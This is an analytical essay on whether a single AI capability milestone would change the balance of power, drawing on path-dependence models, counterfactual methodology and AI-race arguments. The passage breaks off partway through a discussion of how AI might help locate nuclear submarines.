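# Whether a single AI capability milestone would change strategic outcomes

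## The question, and the dispute between decisive events and structural forces

An AI capability milestone is the first time an AI system can do a specified task, such as carry out AI research without human help. A strategic outcome is a lasting change in the military balance, in the concentration of economic power, or in who governs and how. Politicians and AI executives often speak as if such milestones led directly to such outcomes. In September 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), took the remark as a sign that this belief was spreading. More recent versions of the belief usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ.

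Whether the belief is right is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened had some condition been different. For example, would the distribution of power look different a generation later if a capability had arrived two years earlier or later, or in Shanghai instead of San Francisco? An outcome is contingent if a small change in earlier events would have altered it, and robust if many different paths would have led to it. People who expect robust outcomes usually point to structural forces, which are slow, broad causes that do not depend on any one event, such as population, industrial capacity and rivalry among states. Historians and economists were arguing about this long before anyone worried about AI, and much of the AI debate repeats their argument with new examples.

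### Three claims that people run together

"This milestone matters" can mean that the world would turn out differently with the capability than without it. It can also mean that the outcome depends on who reaches the capability first, or on when someone reaches it, whoever that is.

The aircraft carrier shows that a technology can matter enormously without much benefiting the country that gets it first. The British Navy invented the carrier in 1918. Britain also had the best battleship fleet in the world, so, according to Horowitz, its admirals imagined the carrier as a base for spotter planes that would help the battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare.

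The early motor car is a case where timing mattered. According to the economist W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gasoline seems to have gained its edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898 because one or two gasoline designs appeared that were better than the steam cars of the time. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to gasoline, their production runs increased its lead, and steam never caught up. If Arthur is right, a better steam car in 1895 might have changed the result, regardless of its inventor's nationality.

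People arguing about AI often use evidence for one claim to support another. For example, someone might argue that AI will transform the economy, infer that their country must have it first, and then infer that a six-month delay would be a disaster. Each inference needs its own evidence, and evidence that a six-month delay would be disastrous is much harder to find than evidence that AI will transform the economy.

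### From a capability to an outcome

Between a milestone and a strategic outcome stand four links:

- The capability is real: the system does the thing reliably, outside a demonstration.
- It gives its owner a lead, which is the time until the nearest rival matches it.
- The owner turns the lead into deployed power, such as weapons in service or reorganised industries.
- That power produces a political result that lasts.

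Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the capability is real. If it is real, there is a 0.5 chance that it gives a meaningful lead. Given the lead, there is a 0.5 chance that the owner deploys it in time, and given deployment, a 0.5 chance that a lasting political result follows. The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, even though each step is at least as likely as not to succeed.

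That 0.10 is the chance for one route only, and it is a mistake to multiply out a single chain and conclude that the danger is small. The same capability might also lead to the same result through another route, such as finance instead of weapons. Suppose that, once the capability exists, each of these two routes has a 0.125 chance of working, independently of the other. The chance that at least one works is then about 0.23, and multiplying by the 0.8 chance that the capability is real gives roughly 0.19. Five such routes would give about 0.39. Adding routes can't raise the figure above 0.8, because they all need the capability to be real, and the gain is smaller if whatever blocks one route tends to block the others.

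The opposite mistake, which is easier to miss, is to overrate the milestone by counting routes to the outcome that bypass it. For example, a large country might have a 0.6 chance of dominating its region through industrial weight and an independent 0.1 chance of doing so through an AI milestone. Its total chance of dominance is then 0.64, and without the milestone it would be 0.60. Dominance is likely, but the milestone adds only 0.04 to its probability. Adding any route raises the total, but it makes the milestone more important only if the route depends on the milestone, and less important if the route bypasses it.

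Horowitz studies what happens between having a technology and having power, whereas most writing about AI dwells on whether the capability is real. In his "adoption capacity" theory, an innovation's effect on the balance of power depends on how much money and organisational upheaval it takes to adopt. For example, the fighter pilots who run an air force may not welcome a machine that makes them less important. He also argues that the source of a technology affects how long a lead lasts. Armies around the world can adopt commercial technology fairly quickly, which shrinks the first mover's advantage, but rivals find it harder to copy work from closed military research.

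The machine gun is Horowitz's example of how much the lead itself can matter. When only one side had machine guns, they helped the attacker. When both sides had them, along with barbed wire, the result was the trench stalemate of the First World War. The capability was the same in both cases. (Horowitz was writing in 2018 about narrow AI, systems built for single tasks such as recognising images, so his forecasts about AI have aged more than his history has.)

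### Why outcomes might come out much the same

Balance-of-power theory holds that states respond to a dominant or rising power by arming themselves and allying against it. If so, a lead tends to prompt rivals to close it, and a bigger lead gives them a stronger incentive to do so. This depends on rivals seeing the threat and having time to respond, which they do when industrial output shifts slowly but might not when an advance is sudden and secret.

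A second structural argument rests on selection. A government may dislike factories, conscription, or drones, but if its neighbours adopt them and grow stronger, it must follow or fall behind. Over time, the surviving states come to resemble one another in the techniques and institutions that generate wealth and force, whatever their founders wanted. Scholars, mostly critics, call the strong form of this view technological determinism. A more defensible form is that the fiercer the military and economic competition, the less room societies have to refuse an effective technology, and the less local choice and politics influence what gets built and how people use it.

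Selection gives reason to expect that somebody will end up using the effective technology, but very little basis for predicting who. People sometimes conclude more than this from it, but a person could accept the whole argument and still think that an accident determined who won.

When the supporting knowledge and demand are in place, several people tend to reach the same idea at around the same time, so the loss of any one inventor would not usually prevent the invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Without Bell, the telephone would still have arrived, probably on the same day. Without the supporting conditions, an early invention may come to nothing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor remark in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that if steam power had been enough to create the industrial revolution, the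 Roman Empire would have had one.

Simultaneous invention is less reassuring the faster an advantage builds. An eight-month gap between two laboratories reaching the same capability is small if the effects take thirty years to arrive, but large if they take six months.

### Why a small event might settle things

Theories on the other side of the dispute hold that timing and accident have lasting effects. Historians and political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a short period when several outcomes are possible, people choose or stumble into one, and it then becomes hard to reverse. A lost battle or a constitutional convention might be one. The idea depends on some mechanism that rules out the other options afterwards, and path dependence is the best-developed account of such a mechanism.

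The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. Railway track gauge is a good example. More than half the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although engineers have usually preferred something wider. Puffert, in *Path dependence*, traces the gauge to the British engineer George Stephenson, who had worked with it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. Later railways copied it so that their trains could run on their neighbours' track. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but the gauge persists because replacements have to fit the track and rolling stock already in place.

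Arthur turned the intuition into a mathematical model, which Puffert illustrates with small numbers. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Before anyone has adopted either technology, half of these people value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each technology improves with use, so every ten adoptions add 1 to its value for everyone who comes later.

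At first each newcomer chooses her favourite, and the lead rises and falls as it would in a series of coin tosses. Now suppose that 80 people have chosen A and 59 have chosen B, and the next arrival prefers B. To her, A is worth 8 + 8 = 16 and B is worth 10 + 5.9 = 15.9, so she chooses A. That adds to A's lead, so everyone after her chooses A too, including those who prefer B. Once either technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, it keeps the market permanently, which Arthur called lock-in.

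An early lead improves a technology's chance of winning even before lock-in. If an indifferent newcomer keeps to her natural preference, lock-in comes at a lead of 21 for either side, and the model becomes the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory. When A leads by x, its chance of eventually winning is (x + 21)/42. (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical note on the model, prints this formula the wrong way round, so that a lead would lower the chance of winning.) A's chance is one half from a level start, and a lead of 7, which a short run of luck can produce, raises it to two thirds. The process is also slower than it sounds, taking 441 adoptions on average from a level start before one side locks in.

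The size of that effect depends on how strongly each adoption encourages later ones. If this feedback were doubled, so that ten adoptions added 2 to a technology's value, the same lead of 7 would give A about an 82 per cent chance. If the feedback were a tenth of its original strength, the lead would make almost no difference, and A's chance would be about 52 per cent.

The same model can include structural forces. Suppose 55 of every 100 newcomers naturally prefer A, instead of 50. The table gives A's chance of winning from different starting points, calculated from the gambler's ruin formulas using Puffert's values.

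| A's position at the start | Newcomers split 50:50 | Newcomers split 55:45 in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 14 behind | 17% | 75% |
| 7 behind | 33% | 94% |
| Level | 50% | 98.5% |
| 7 ahead | 67% | over 99% |
| 14 ahead | 83% | over 99% |

The right-hand column casts doubt on the argument that path dependence makes early leads decisive. A mild tilt in underlying preferences, repeated over hundreds of adoptions, outweighs a moderate early lead. B becomes the favourite only when it is about 18 ahead, which is most of the way to lock-in. The model still has increasing returns and a point of no return, but in most runs the structurally favoured side reaches that point first.

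Some processes have no point of no return. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it (hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out), new adopters choose whichever technology is behind, and the model settles at a stable split regardless of the early choices. Arthur calls processes "ergodic" when early accidents don't affect the eventual outcome in this way, and he thought historians should explain them differently from processes in which those accidents have lasting effects. He contrasted Friedrich Engels's view that another man would have filled Napoleon's place with Benedetto Croce's view that unimportant events can totally change the human world. On Arthur's analysis, Engels is right about some processes and Croce about others, depending on whether returns diminish or increase with adoption.

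Arthur defined a small event as one outside the observer's knowledge, too fine for the observer's model to capture. Someone who knew when every adopter would arrive could predict the winner. Calling an outcome contingent therefore partly reflects how much the analyst has left out.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the most persistent critics of this view. They accept that early choices persist, and that people sometimes regret choices whose drawbacks nobody could have foreseen. But they doubt that markets stay stuck with something worse when people can see the better option and can afford to switch. In a version of Arthur's model, A starts at 10 and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Newcomers who compare only current values always pick A, even though B would have overtaken it after 30 adoptions and been worth 31 against A's 19 after 90.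 Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the owner of B would notice this, sell below cost at the start, and recover the money later. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) argued that showing lock-in could happen does not show that it does. They also questioned the famous example of the QWERTY keyboard, since the ergonomic studies they cited put the advantage of the rival Dvorak layout at two to six per cent at most.

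This is a good objection to loose claims about QWERTY, but it bears less on strategic outcomes because it is about inefficiency, or whether society as a whole ends up with the worse product. A contest between states or firms is about who wins, and two equally efficient outcomes can leave quite different people in charge. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme doesn't account for winners and losers.

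Foresight can also make lock-in more likely. In the later version of his model, published in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) found that rational expectations about what others will choose can have this effect, since everyone wants to be on the winning side. Players with foresight may also fight harder for an early lead because they expect it to last. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said the company launched its Java programming language on the basis of Arthur's ideas.

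Liebowitz and Margolis are more convincing when they warn against analogies from biology. Extinct turtles do not come back when shells become useful again, but drivers who gave up large engines can go back to them. Strategic outcomes also differ in how reversible they are. A firm that loses its market can sometimes return with a better product, but a state's loss of independence is closer to permanent.

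### How one case can be both

Whether the triumph of the gasoline car was contingent depends on which outcome one asks about. Some kind of engine would almost certainly have replaced the horse, since steam, electric and gasoline engines were all competing to do so in the 1890s, and the loss of any one of them would not have saved the horse. On Arthur's account, whether gasoline won depended on a period of about two years, though he warned that engineering claims about what steam might have become deserve caution. Gasoline then kept its place for about a century, but battery-electric cars now take a growing share of new sales as batteries get cheaper and governments regulate emissions.

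So an event may have determined which engine dominated the twentieth century, while structural forces ensured that there was an engine to choose and are now gradually undoing the choice. People who study what-if history call this last kind of claim a second-order counterfactual, meaning that even if an event had gone differently, later events would have undone the change and returned history to its course. The next section discusses how to judge such claims. Because effects can fade, a claim that an event was decisive should specify a time period. An AI milestone could settle a crisis in 2030 and have no effect on the distribution of power in 2060. Without a stated period, two people could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether the milestone was decisive.

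### The same dispute, about AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for the strongest version of the decisive-event view. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. He took seriously the possibility that the first project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would gain such an advantage.

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that if AI systems can speed up the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), a lead of only months could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and substantially superhuman AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) classes both ideas under a "dominance doctrine", which holds that any gap between the leader and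 the rest can only grow once AI does most of the AI research. According to the paper, the doctrine also assumes that the leader can keep its own system under control.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", hold that AGI is not a milestone at all. They wrote the essay after the release of OpenAI's o3 model, when several commentators were already calling o3 a kind of AGI, and they compare AGI with the atomic bomb on two tests:

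- **Observability:** whether people can tell that someone has reached the goal. Nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion, whereas no clear threshold of capability marks the arrival of AGI.
- **Immediate impact:** whether the world changes at once. They credit the bomb with contributing to a quick end to the Second World War and with ushering in a new world order. They expect the effects of AI to take decades, because firms have to develop products, train workers and reorganise before a new capability raises output.

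The tests rest on a distinction between capability and power. Capability, or what a system can do on a specified task, is a property of the system itself. Power is the ability to change the world around it, which depends on whether people let the system do things like act on the internet, order materials, or direct experiments. Training can raise a system's capability, but its power rises only when somebody gives it access and authority. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep withholding both, however capable the systems become.

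In terms of Arthur's model, the two camps disagree about the returns to being ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in AI makes the next advance come faster, so the lead grows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect knowledge to leak and rivals to catch up, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, most of them in private companies, and that is too many to keep secrets. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones at the time, and thought it mattered more which country spreads AI through its economy. That view draws on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose theory is based on the history of industrial revolutions.

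Both arguments are somewhat weaker than they look. A gap that "can only grow" may be a gap in capability and not in time. If two developers follow the same accelerating curve six months apart, the distance between their systems keeps widening, but the follower is still six months behind. Growth in capability alone cannot make the lead permanent. The leader has to turn its lead into deployed power within those six months, for example by disarming the follower or cutting off its supply of chips.

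Narayanan and Kapoor's observability test can count against their own conclusion. They treat the lack of a visible threshold as a reason to think AGI will not matter much as an event. But states balance against capabilities they can see. If nobody outside a laboratory can tell what its systems can do, rivals may learn about a dangerous lead only when its owner uses it.

They also accept that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might bring "some discontinuities in impact". They want early warning systems for it, but insist that it is different from AGI and could come before or after it. In a note to the essay, they leave military AI for later work. Their case is therefore strongest on economic power, where slow adoption by millions of firms is the bottleneck. The dominance doctrine rests mostly on weapons, and an army can use a new weapon without waiting for millions of firms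 to reorganise.

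## How claims about what might have happened are tested

Anyone who says that the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand caused the First World War is also saying that, if he had lived, there would probably have been no war. Nearly every causal claim about history implies a counterfactual like this one. (The exception is a claim that something was sufficient for an outcome. If one crisis was enough to start a war, another might have been enough too, so the claim leaves open what would have happened without it.)

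Nobody can observe what would have happened if an event had gone differently. Historians can read the telegrams that governments sent in July 1914, but they have no record of what those governments would have done if the archduke had survived. The historian E. H. Carr called what-ifs parlour games, and his complaint is serious because, with no evidence to stop them, people can pick whichever turning point they like and imagine whatever suits their politics.

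Researchers can occasionally test claims about what might have happened by comparing similar events whose outcomes differed largely by chance. Whether an assassin's shot kills its target is largely chance, so the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful attempts on leaders' lives with failed ones. The political scientist Jack Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, cites their result as strong evidence that individual leaders matter, because successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change while failed ones did not. This method needs many similar events. For a single event, such as the first AI system to reach some capability, people have to judge the quality of the argument, and scholars have developed rules for doing so.

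### The rules

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria, which Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, discusses one at a time:

- Clarity: state exactly what changes and what would follow from it.
- Logical consistency: the steps of the argument must not contradict each other or the change that starts it.
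- Historical consistency: alter as few well-established facts as possible. This is the "minimal-rewrite rule".
- Theoretical consistency: the principles that link cause to effect should agree with well-established theory.
- Statistical consistency: they should also agree with well-established statistical findings.
- Projectability: they should yield predictions that someone can check against other, real cases.

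An argument about American railways breaks the rule on logical consistency. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because people would have developed the internal combustion engine sooner. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to make cars would also have had the technology to make railways. Fogel's conclusion could still be right, but this argument can't support it.

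Levy merges the last three criteria because a generalisation that fails statistical tests or predicts nothing elsewhere isn't well established. He also wants analysts to describe the starting conditions accurately, keep predictions short, consider whether later events would have restored the original course, and compare the counterfactual with its best rival.

Predictions should have few steps because the chances of successive steps multiply, including those between an AI milestone and a strategic outcome. In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and founds a new artistic style, which holds back romanticism and then nationalism, so that there is no world war and no Holocaust. Even if each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance, the whole story is only about 3 per cent likely.

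Mozart's survival might still have changed the twentieth century in some other way. Lebow therefore asks people to say whether they are predicting one specific world, a class of similar worlds, or any world other than the real one. The claim that history would have been different is much easier to defend than the claim that Germany would have stayed peaceful.

### Later events that restore the original course

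A second-order counterfactual (Levy prefers "redirecting counterfactual") can depend on luck. Some accounts treat the 1965 Viet Cong attack on an American base at Pleiku as an important cause of the escalation of the Vietnam War. The national security adviser McGeorge Bundy thought otherwise, saying that Pleikus were like streetcars because another would come along soon.

People can also restore the original course deliberately, by acting to prevent a future they foresee and don't want. Lebow argues that if the archduke had survived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany by 1917 to give up its plan for a quick offensive against France and adopt a defensive strategy, which would have made war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders could see this change coming and took it as a reason to fight while they still could, so the trend Lebow expected to bring peace would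 probably have led to war anyway.

Levy's reply is persuasive about Germany's motive, but it doesn't show that Germany would have found another occasion for war. In July 1914 German leaders also thought they had to support Austria-Hungary, and that need would have been less pressing if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had not been assassinated. Levy himself would first ask whether the other conditions that favoured war in 1914 would have lasted another two or three years.

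After a counterfactual change, history may take years to return to its actual course. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, historians of the Spanish Armada, think that better weather or better communication might have let Spain land an army in 1588, and Lebow adds that this army would almost certainly have conquered England. But they expect that England would have freed itself fairly soon, because Philip II's successor was a much less capable ruler with an overextended empire. On this account, the Armada's defeat was decisive for England in 1600 but perhaps no longer in 1700.

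### Small changes and miracles

A plausible-world counterfactual starts from something that could easily have happened. The standard example is Archduke Franz Ferdinand's survival. One attempt on his life had already failed that day when his car took a wrong turn and stopped in front of Gavrilo Princip, who shot him. Levy thinks the plot had been more likely to fail than to succeed.

An event that could easily have gone the other way may still have changed very little. A change in a few disputed Florida ballots would have given Al Gore the presidency in 2000. The political scientist Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, the intelligence failures and the public mood, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq too. Many people believe he would not have, and critics contest Harvey's conclusion, but his method separates how easily the event could have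 changed from what would have followed, two questions that people often merge.

Even a small change to the past can remove the conditions for the event being considered. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the very close election of 1960. He was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy, so he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But he might also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and Cuba might then not have been communist when the Soviets wanted to place missiles there.

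A miracle counterfactual ignores how the change could have come about. John Mueller, for example, imagined the Cold War without nuclear weapons. He argued that the superpowers would have stayed at peace anyway, because they were broadly satisfied with what they had and remembered the Second World War. Lebow classes this as a miracle because removing nuclear weapons altogether would require rewriting a century of science, although small changes could have altered when they arrived. He also objects that Mueller left the rest of Cold War history in place, including the Cuban missile crisis, even though Nikita Khrushchev would have had little reason to send conventional missiles to Cuba.

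Implausible counterfactuals are still useful for working out what a theory implies. If states always balance against a dominant power, one state should rarely take over a whole system. Lars-Erik Cederman checked this in simulated worlds and found that one state regularly took over, especially when defence was stronger than attack, the condition under which the theory should have held best. This casts doubt on the claim that rivalry automatically leads to balancing, though a simulation can't establish how real states behave.

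### Whether the rules are too strict

Lebow makes a good case that many of the proposed criteria are unworkable. Theories of international relations mostly concern structures, such as the distribution of power or the type of government, and only a huge change, usually a miracle, would alter one of those. Plausible counterfactuals rely on small changes, such as an illness, a wrong turn or an undelivered message, which no theory of politics covers. So a counterfactual that follows the minimal-rewrite rule will tend to break the rule requiring consistency with established theory, and vice versa. Lebow adds that international relations has no generally accepted theories.

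Lebow is equally doubtful about James Fearon's proposal to consider only causes that are close to their effects in time and space, because a change big enough to test a theory will usually have many consequences. His own eight criteria rely more on clarity, completeness and logical consistency. He accepts that they can weed out bad counterfactuals but can't prove that any are true.

Levy's later version is less strict. He asks for consistency with empirical evidence, which can include documents and case studies as well as statistics, and he allows different theories to support different links in the causal chain. Virmajoki goes further and recommends mapping the range of histories that each school of thought permits, without choosing one. He also notes that a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause.

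How strictly a counterfactual is tested should depend on its purpose. Lebow mainly wants scholars to notice that history could have gone differently, and a loosely argued scenario can do that. A government deciding whether to risk a war over a six-month lead in AI needs a good estimate of what those six months would change, so it has much more reason to insist on Levy's rules.

### What experts do with close calls

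Experts don't apply any of these rules evenly. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that once people know how something turned out, they find it hard to remember being unsure, a tendency called hindsight bias. Lebow gives the example of scholars whose theories had not predicted a peaceful end to the Cold War, but who later said those theories had made one nearly inevitable.

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow studied how specialists react to close calls, moments when history supposedly came near to breaking a covering law. A covering law is a general rule that explains particular events, such as "nuclear deterrence prevents war between great powers". In studies with 87 specialists in the first two and 63 in a third, those attached to such laws tended to dismiss the close calls that threatened them.

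A believer in nuclear deterrence can dispute the claim that the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended in nuclear war in three ways. She can deny that events could easily have gone differently, perhaps because Kennedy was never going to order an invasion. If she accepts that he might have ordered one, she can deny that it would have led to nuclear war. If she accepts that some fighting would have followed, she can argue, using a second-order counterfactual, that both governments would have stopped it before it spread.

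Any of these replies might be correct, and Levy's rules require people to consider all of them, but people use them selectively. In a survey that Lebow describes, the specialists most committed to theories were also the most dismissive of plausible-world counterfactuals and the most likely to say that later events would have put history back on track. A useful check is to ask whether someone would accept the same defence from an opponent.

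The wording of a question also affects the answers. Tetlock and Lebow asked specialists when some kind of peaceful ending to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. These should be the same moment, but the specialists saw substantially more room for a different outcome when they considered the violent endings, even though the two questions were almost next to each other in the questionnaire.

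One remedy for hindsight bias is to "unpack" the alternatives, which means describing particular ways in which events might have gone differently. Unpacking can produce the opposite error, as Tetlock and Lebow found when it led specialists to assign too much probability to too many scenarios. In an invented example, a specialist might put the chance of a violent ending at 20 per cent. Asked separately about an air strike that escalates, a clash at sea, an invasion and an accidental launch, she might give each one 10 per cent. If no two of these can happen together, their combined chance is 40 per cent, twice what she gave to violence of every kind.

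Imagined outcomes probably seem more likely partly because they are vivid. Lee Ross and colleagues gave people made-up accounts of patients' lives after therapy. The readers still rated those outcomes as more likely after learning that the researchers had invented them. A detailed scenario about AI could have the same effect, whether it describes a sudden victory or a slow and harmless spread.

Putting numbers on beliefs at least exposes inconsistencies of this kind. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) did this in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, a pilot study of American policy towards China. They interviewed 15 experts, sorted opinion into four schools, and estimated the probability that each school would give to five possible futures. They then recalculated the probabilities for four hypothetical changes to the past, and the forecasts hardly changed. For the school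 most worried about China, the estimated chance that China would lash out militarily within ten years fell only from 39 to 32 per cent if the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences.

This is weaker evidence that outcomes are robust than it appears. The researchers estimated the probabilities themselves from what the experts had said and written, so the study is about beliefs rather than what China would have done. Their model also let each change affect the forecasts only through beliefs about China's intentions and capabilities. Better defences might deter an attack by making it more likely to fail, without altering either, and the model left out that effect.

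### "Whoever builds AGI first will dominate"

The claim that whoever builds AGI first will dominate is common in arguments about AI, but it is too vague to judge. Definitions of AGI differ, so two countries could both say they built it first. The winner might be ahead by a few days or by five years. "Dominate" might mean selling the most software or dictating the terms of a peace treaty. The claim also has no deadline, so it can never be proven wrong.

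The claim that whoever builds AGI first will dominate implies that the runner-up would have dominated had it won the race. Suppose that China trails the United States because it lacks advanced chips. Imagining China in the lead then requires changing its chip industry, American export policy and probably much else. The imagined China would be more powerful than the real one even without AGI. Imagining a delay of some months requires changing much less, since an accident could cause one.

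The usual argument for the claim may also repeat Fogel's mistake. If AI makes AI research so easy that the leader's progress accelerates sharply, a rival a few months behind should soon find research easy too. Anyone making this argument has to say what would hold the rival back, such as a shortage of chips, and assume that obstacle throughout.

A version that people could judge might read:

> In 2028 an American company builds the first AI system that can complete a month-long AI research project without human help. Its nearest Chinese rival is two months behind, but a fire in a data centre delays the rival by another ten months. The delay raises by at least ten percentage points the chance that, by the end of 2031, China accepts limits on its nuclear forces or its AI computing that the United States does not accept.

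Independent testers could measure the capability and the delay by giving both systems the same research projects. Outsiders could probably recognise the outcome. The claim is much narrower than the slogan, and someone concerned with economic power, or power within a country, would need to write a different one.

This counterfactual still needs an argument. It relies on the generalisation that a state with a temporary technological lead can extract one-sided concessions, and the American atomic monopoly is an obvious case to check that against. The argument also has to account for China's response. Chinese leaders who saw the gap might steal the American system, or threaten war before the United States had turned its lead into weapons, much as Levy thinks German leaders would have acted before 1917. The rival counterfactual is that China's existing nuclear forces would let it refuse any such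 demand, with or without the fire. People who believe that need an argument too, because "no effect" is also a claim about what would happen.

### When the event has not happened yet

Levy remarks that working out the consequences of a counterfactual raises the same problems as forecasting, and that today's forecasts later become counterfactuals. With forecasts, however, people can write down their probabilities before they know the result. This protects them from hindsight bias, but vivid scenarios can still distort their estimates.

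The minimal-rewrite rule needs adapting for forecasts, since there is no actual history of 2031 to stay close to. A forecaster has to consider a range of possible futures and make the same small change in each. It is easy to change other things by accident, as Virmajoki's example of a missing breakfast shows. Asking what he would eat if the oatmeal disappeared from his kitchen is different from asking what he usually eats on mornings without oatmeal. On some of those mornings he hasn't been shopping, so there is probably no bread either. On others his children have eaten the oatmeal, and he still has bread.

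The same confusion could make an AI lead look decisive when it has no effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China's chance of making a one-sided concession depends only on whether it is short of chips, and is 30 per cent if it is and 10 per cent if it isn't. The chance of a shortage is 50 per cent. The Chinese developer is either twelve months behind or two months behind, and the chance that it is twelve months behind is 80 per cent with a shortage and 20 per cent without one.

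Among the futures with a twelve-month gap, four in five involve a chip shortage, so the chance of a concession is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 per cent. Among those with a two-month gap, one in five does, and the chance is 14 per cent. The 12-point difference is enough to satisfy the rewritten claim, even though the lead caused none of it. The claim specifies a fire because a fire can delay the developer without being evidence about China's chip supply, economy or army.

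In the real world, researchers can score a forecast of what would follow an event, such as a fire, only if the event happens. In a simulated world, they can score forecasts of what happens both with and without the event, because they can change it and run the history again. According to Scoblic and colleagues, such work supports the view that the best forecasters can put well-calibrated odds on events, meaning that things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. But a simulation has fixed rules, and the dispute about AI is largely over what the rules are. Outside simulations, forecasters can more easily build a track record on the separate steps between a milestone and its strategic outcome, such as how many months a rival will take to match a new system, or whether an army will have it in service by a given date.

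## Arguments that an AI milestone could decide who holds power

### From a lead of months to a disarmed rival

A six-month lead in military technology is usually worth little. Aschenbrenner thinks a six-month lead in AI could be worth everything. His argument has three steps:

1. Recursive self-improvement turns a short lead into a large gap in capability. If research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.
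2. The leader puts its systems to work on military research and gets weapons that its rival can't match.
3. Those weapons defeat the rival, even one with nuclear weapons, before it catches up.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a prediction that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over countries without it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains the reasoning that large groups of AI systems working together would speed up technological and economic progress, and that superiority in both would lead to military superiority.

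Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, put new "wonder weapons" first among the five problems in his Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He also asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, all as capable as the top 1 per cent of humans. Nobody can say exactly what a wonder weapon would be, but the usual suggestions include a cyberattack that disarms the enemy and surveillance that reveals its whole nuclear arsenal (Weisiger, 2025, *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*).

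These weapons would take very different amounts of time to build. Software that breaks into computers could be ready soon after the model that writes it, whereas watching every ocean requires factories, satellites and years of launches. A leader with a six-month lead might finish the software before its rival caught up in AI, but the rival would probably catch up long before the satellites were in orbit.

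### The second-strike condition

Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence, but they set out what the winner would need to gain a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to leap forward, because rivals could match gradual improvement with their own projects. The leader would also have to defeat its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

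North Korea shows why the second condition is hard to meet. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. If he is right, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the leading country conquer a nuclear rival.

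The condition applies only to complete domination. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers also compete over things they would not risk nuclear war over. An AI lead could therefore decide who controls a smaller neighbour without affecting any great power's deterrent.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons before launch, disrupt the networks that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles in flight.

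### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines can stay submerged for months, and seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them. But modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, from detectors that sense the magnetic effect of a steel hull, and from satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) suggests adding satellites that use lasers to detect submarines down to 200 metres, and underwater drones to follow each submarine.

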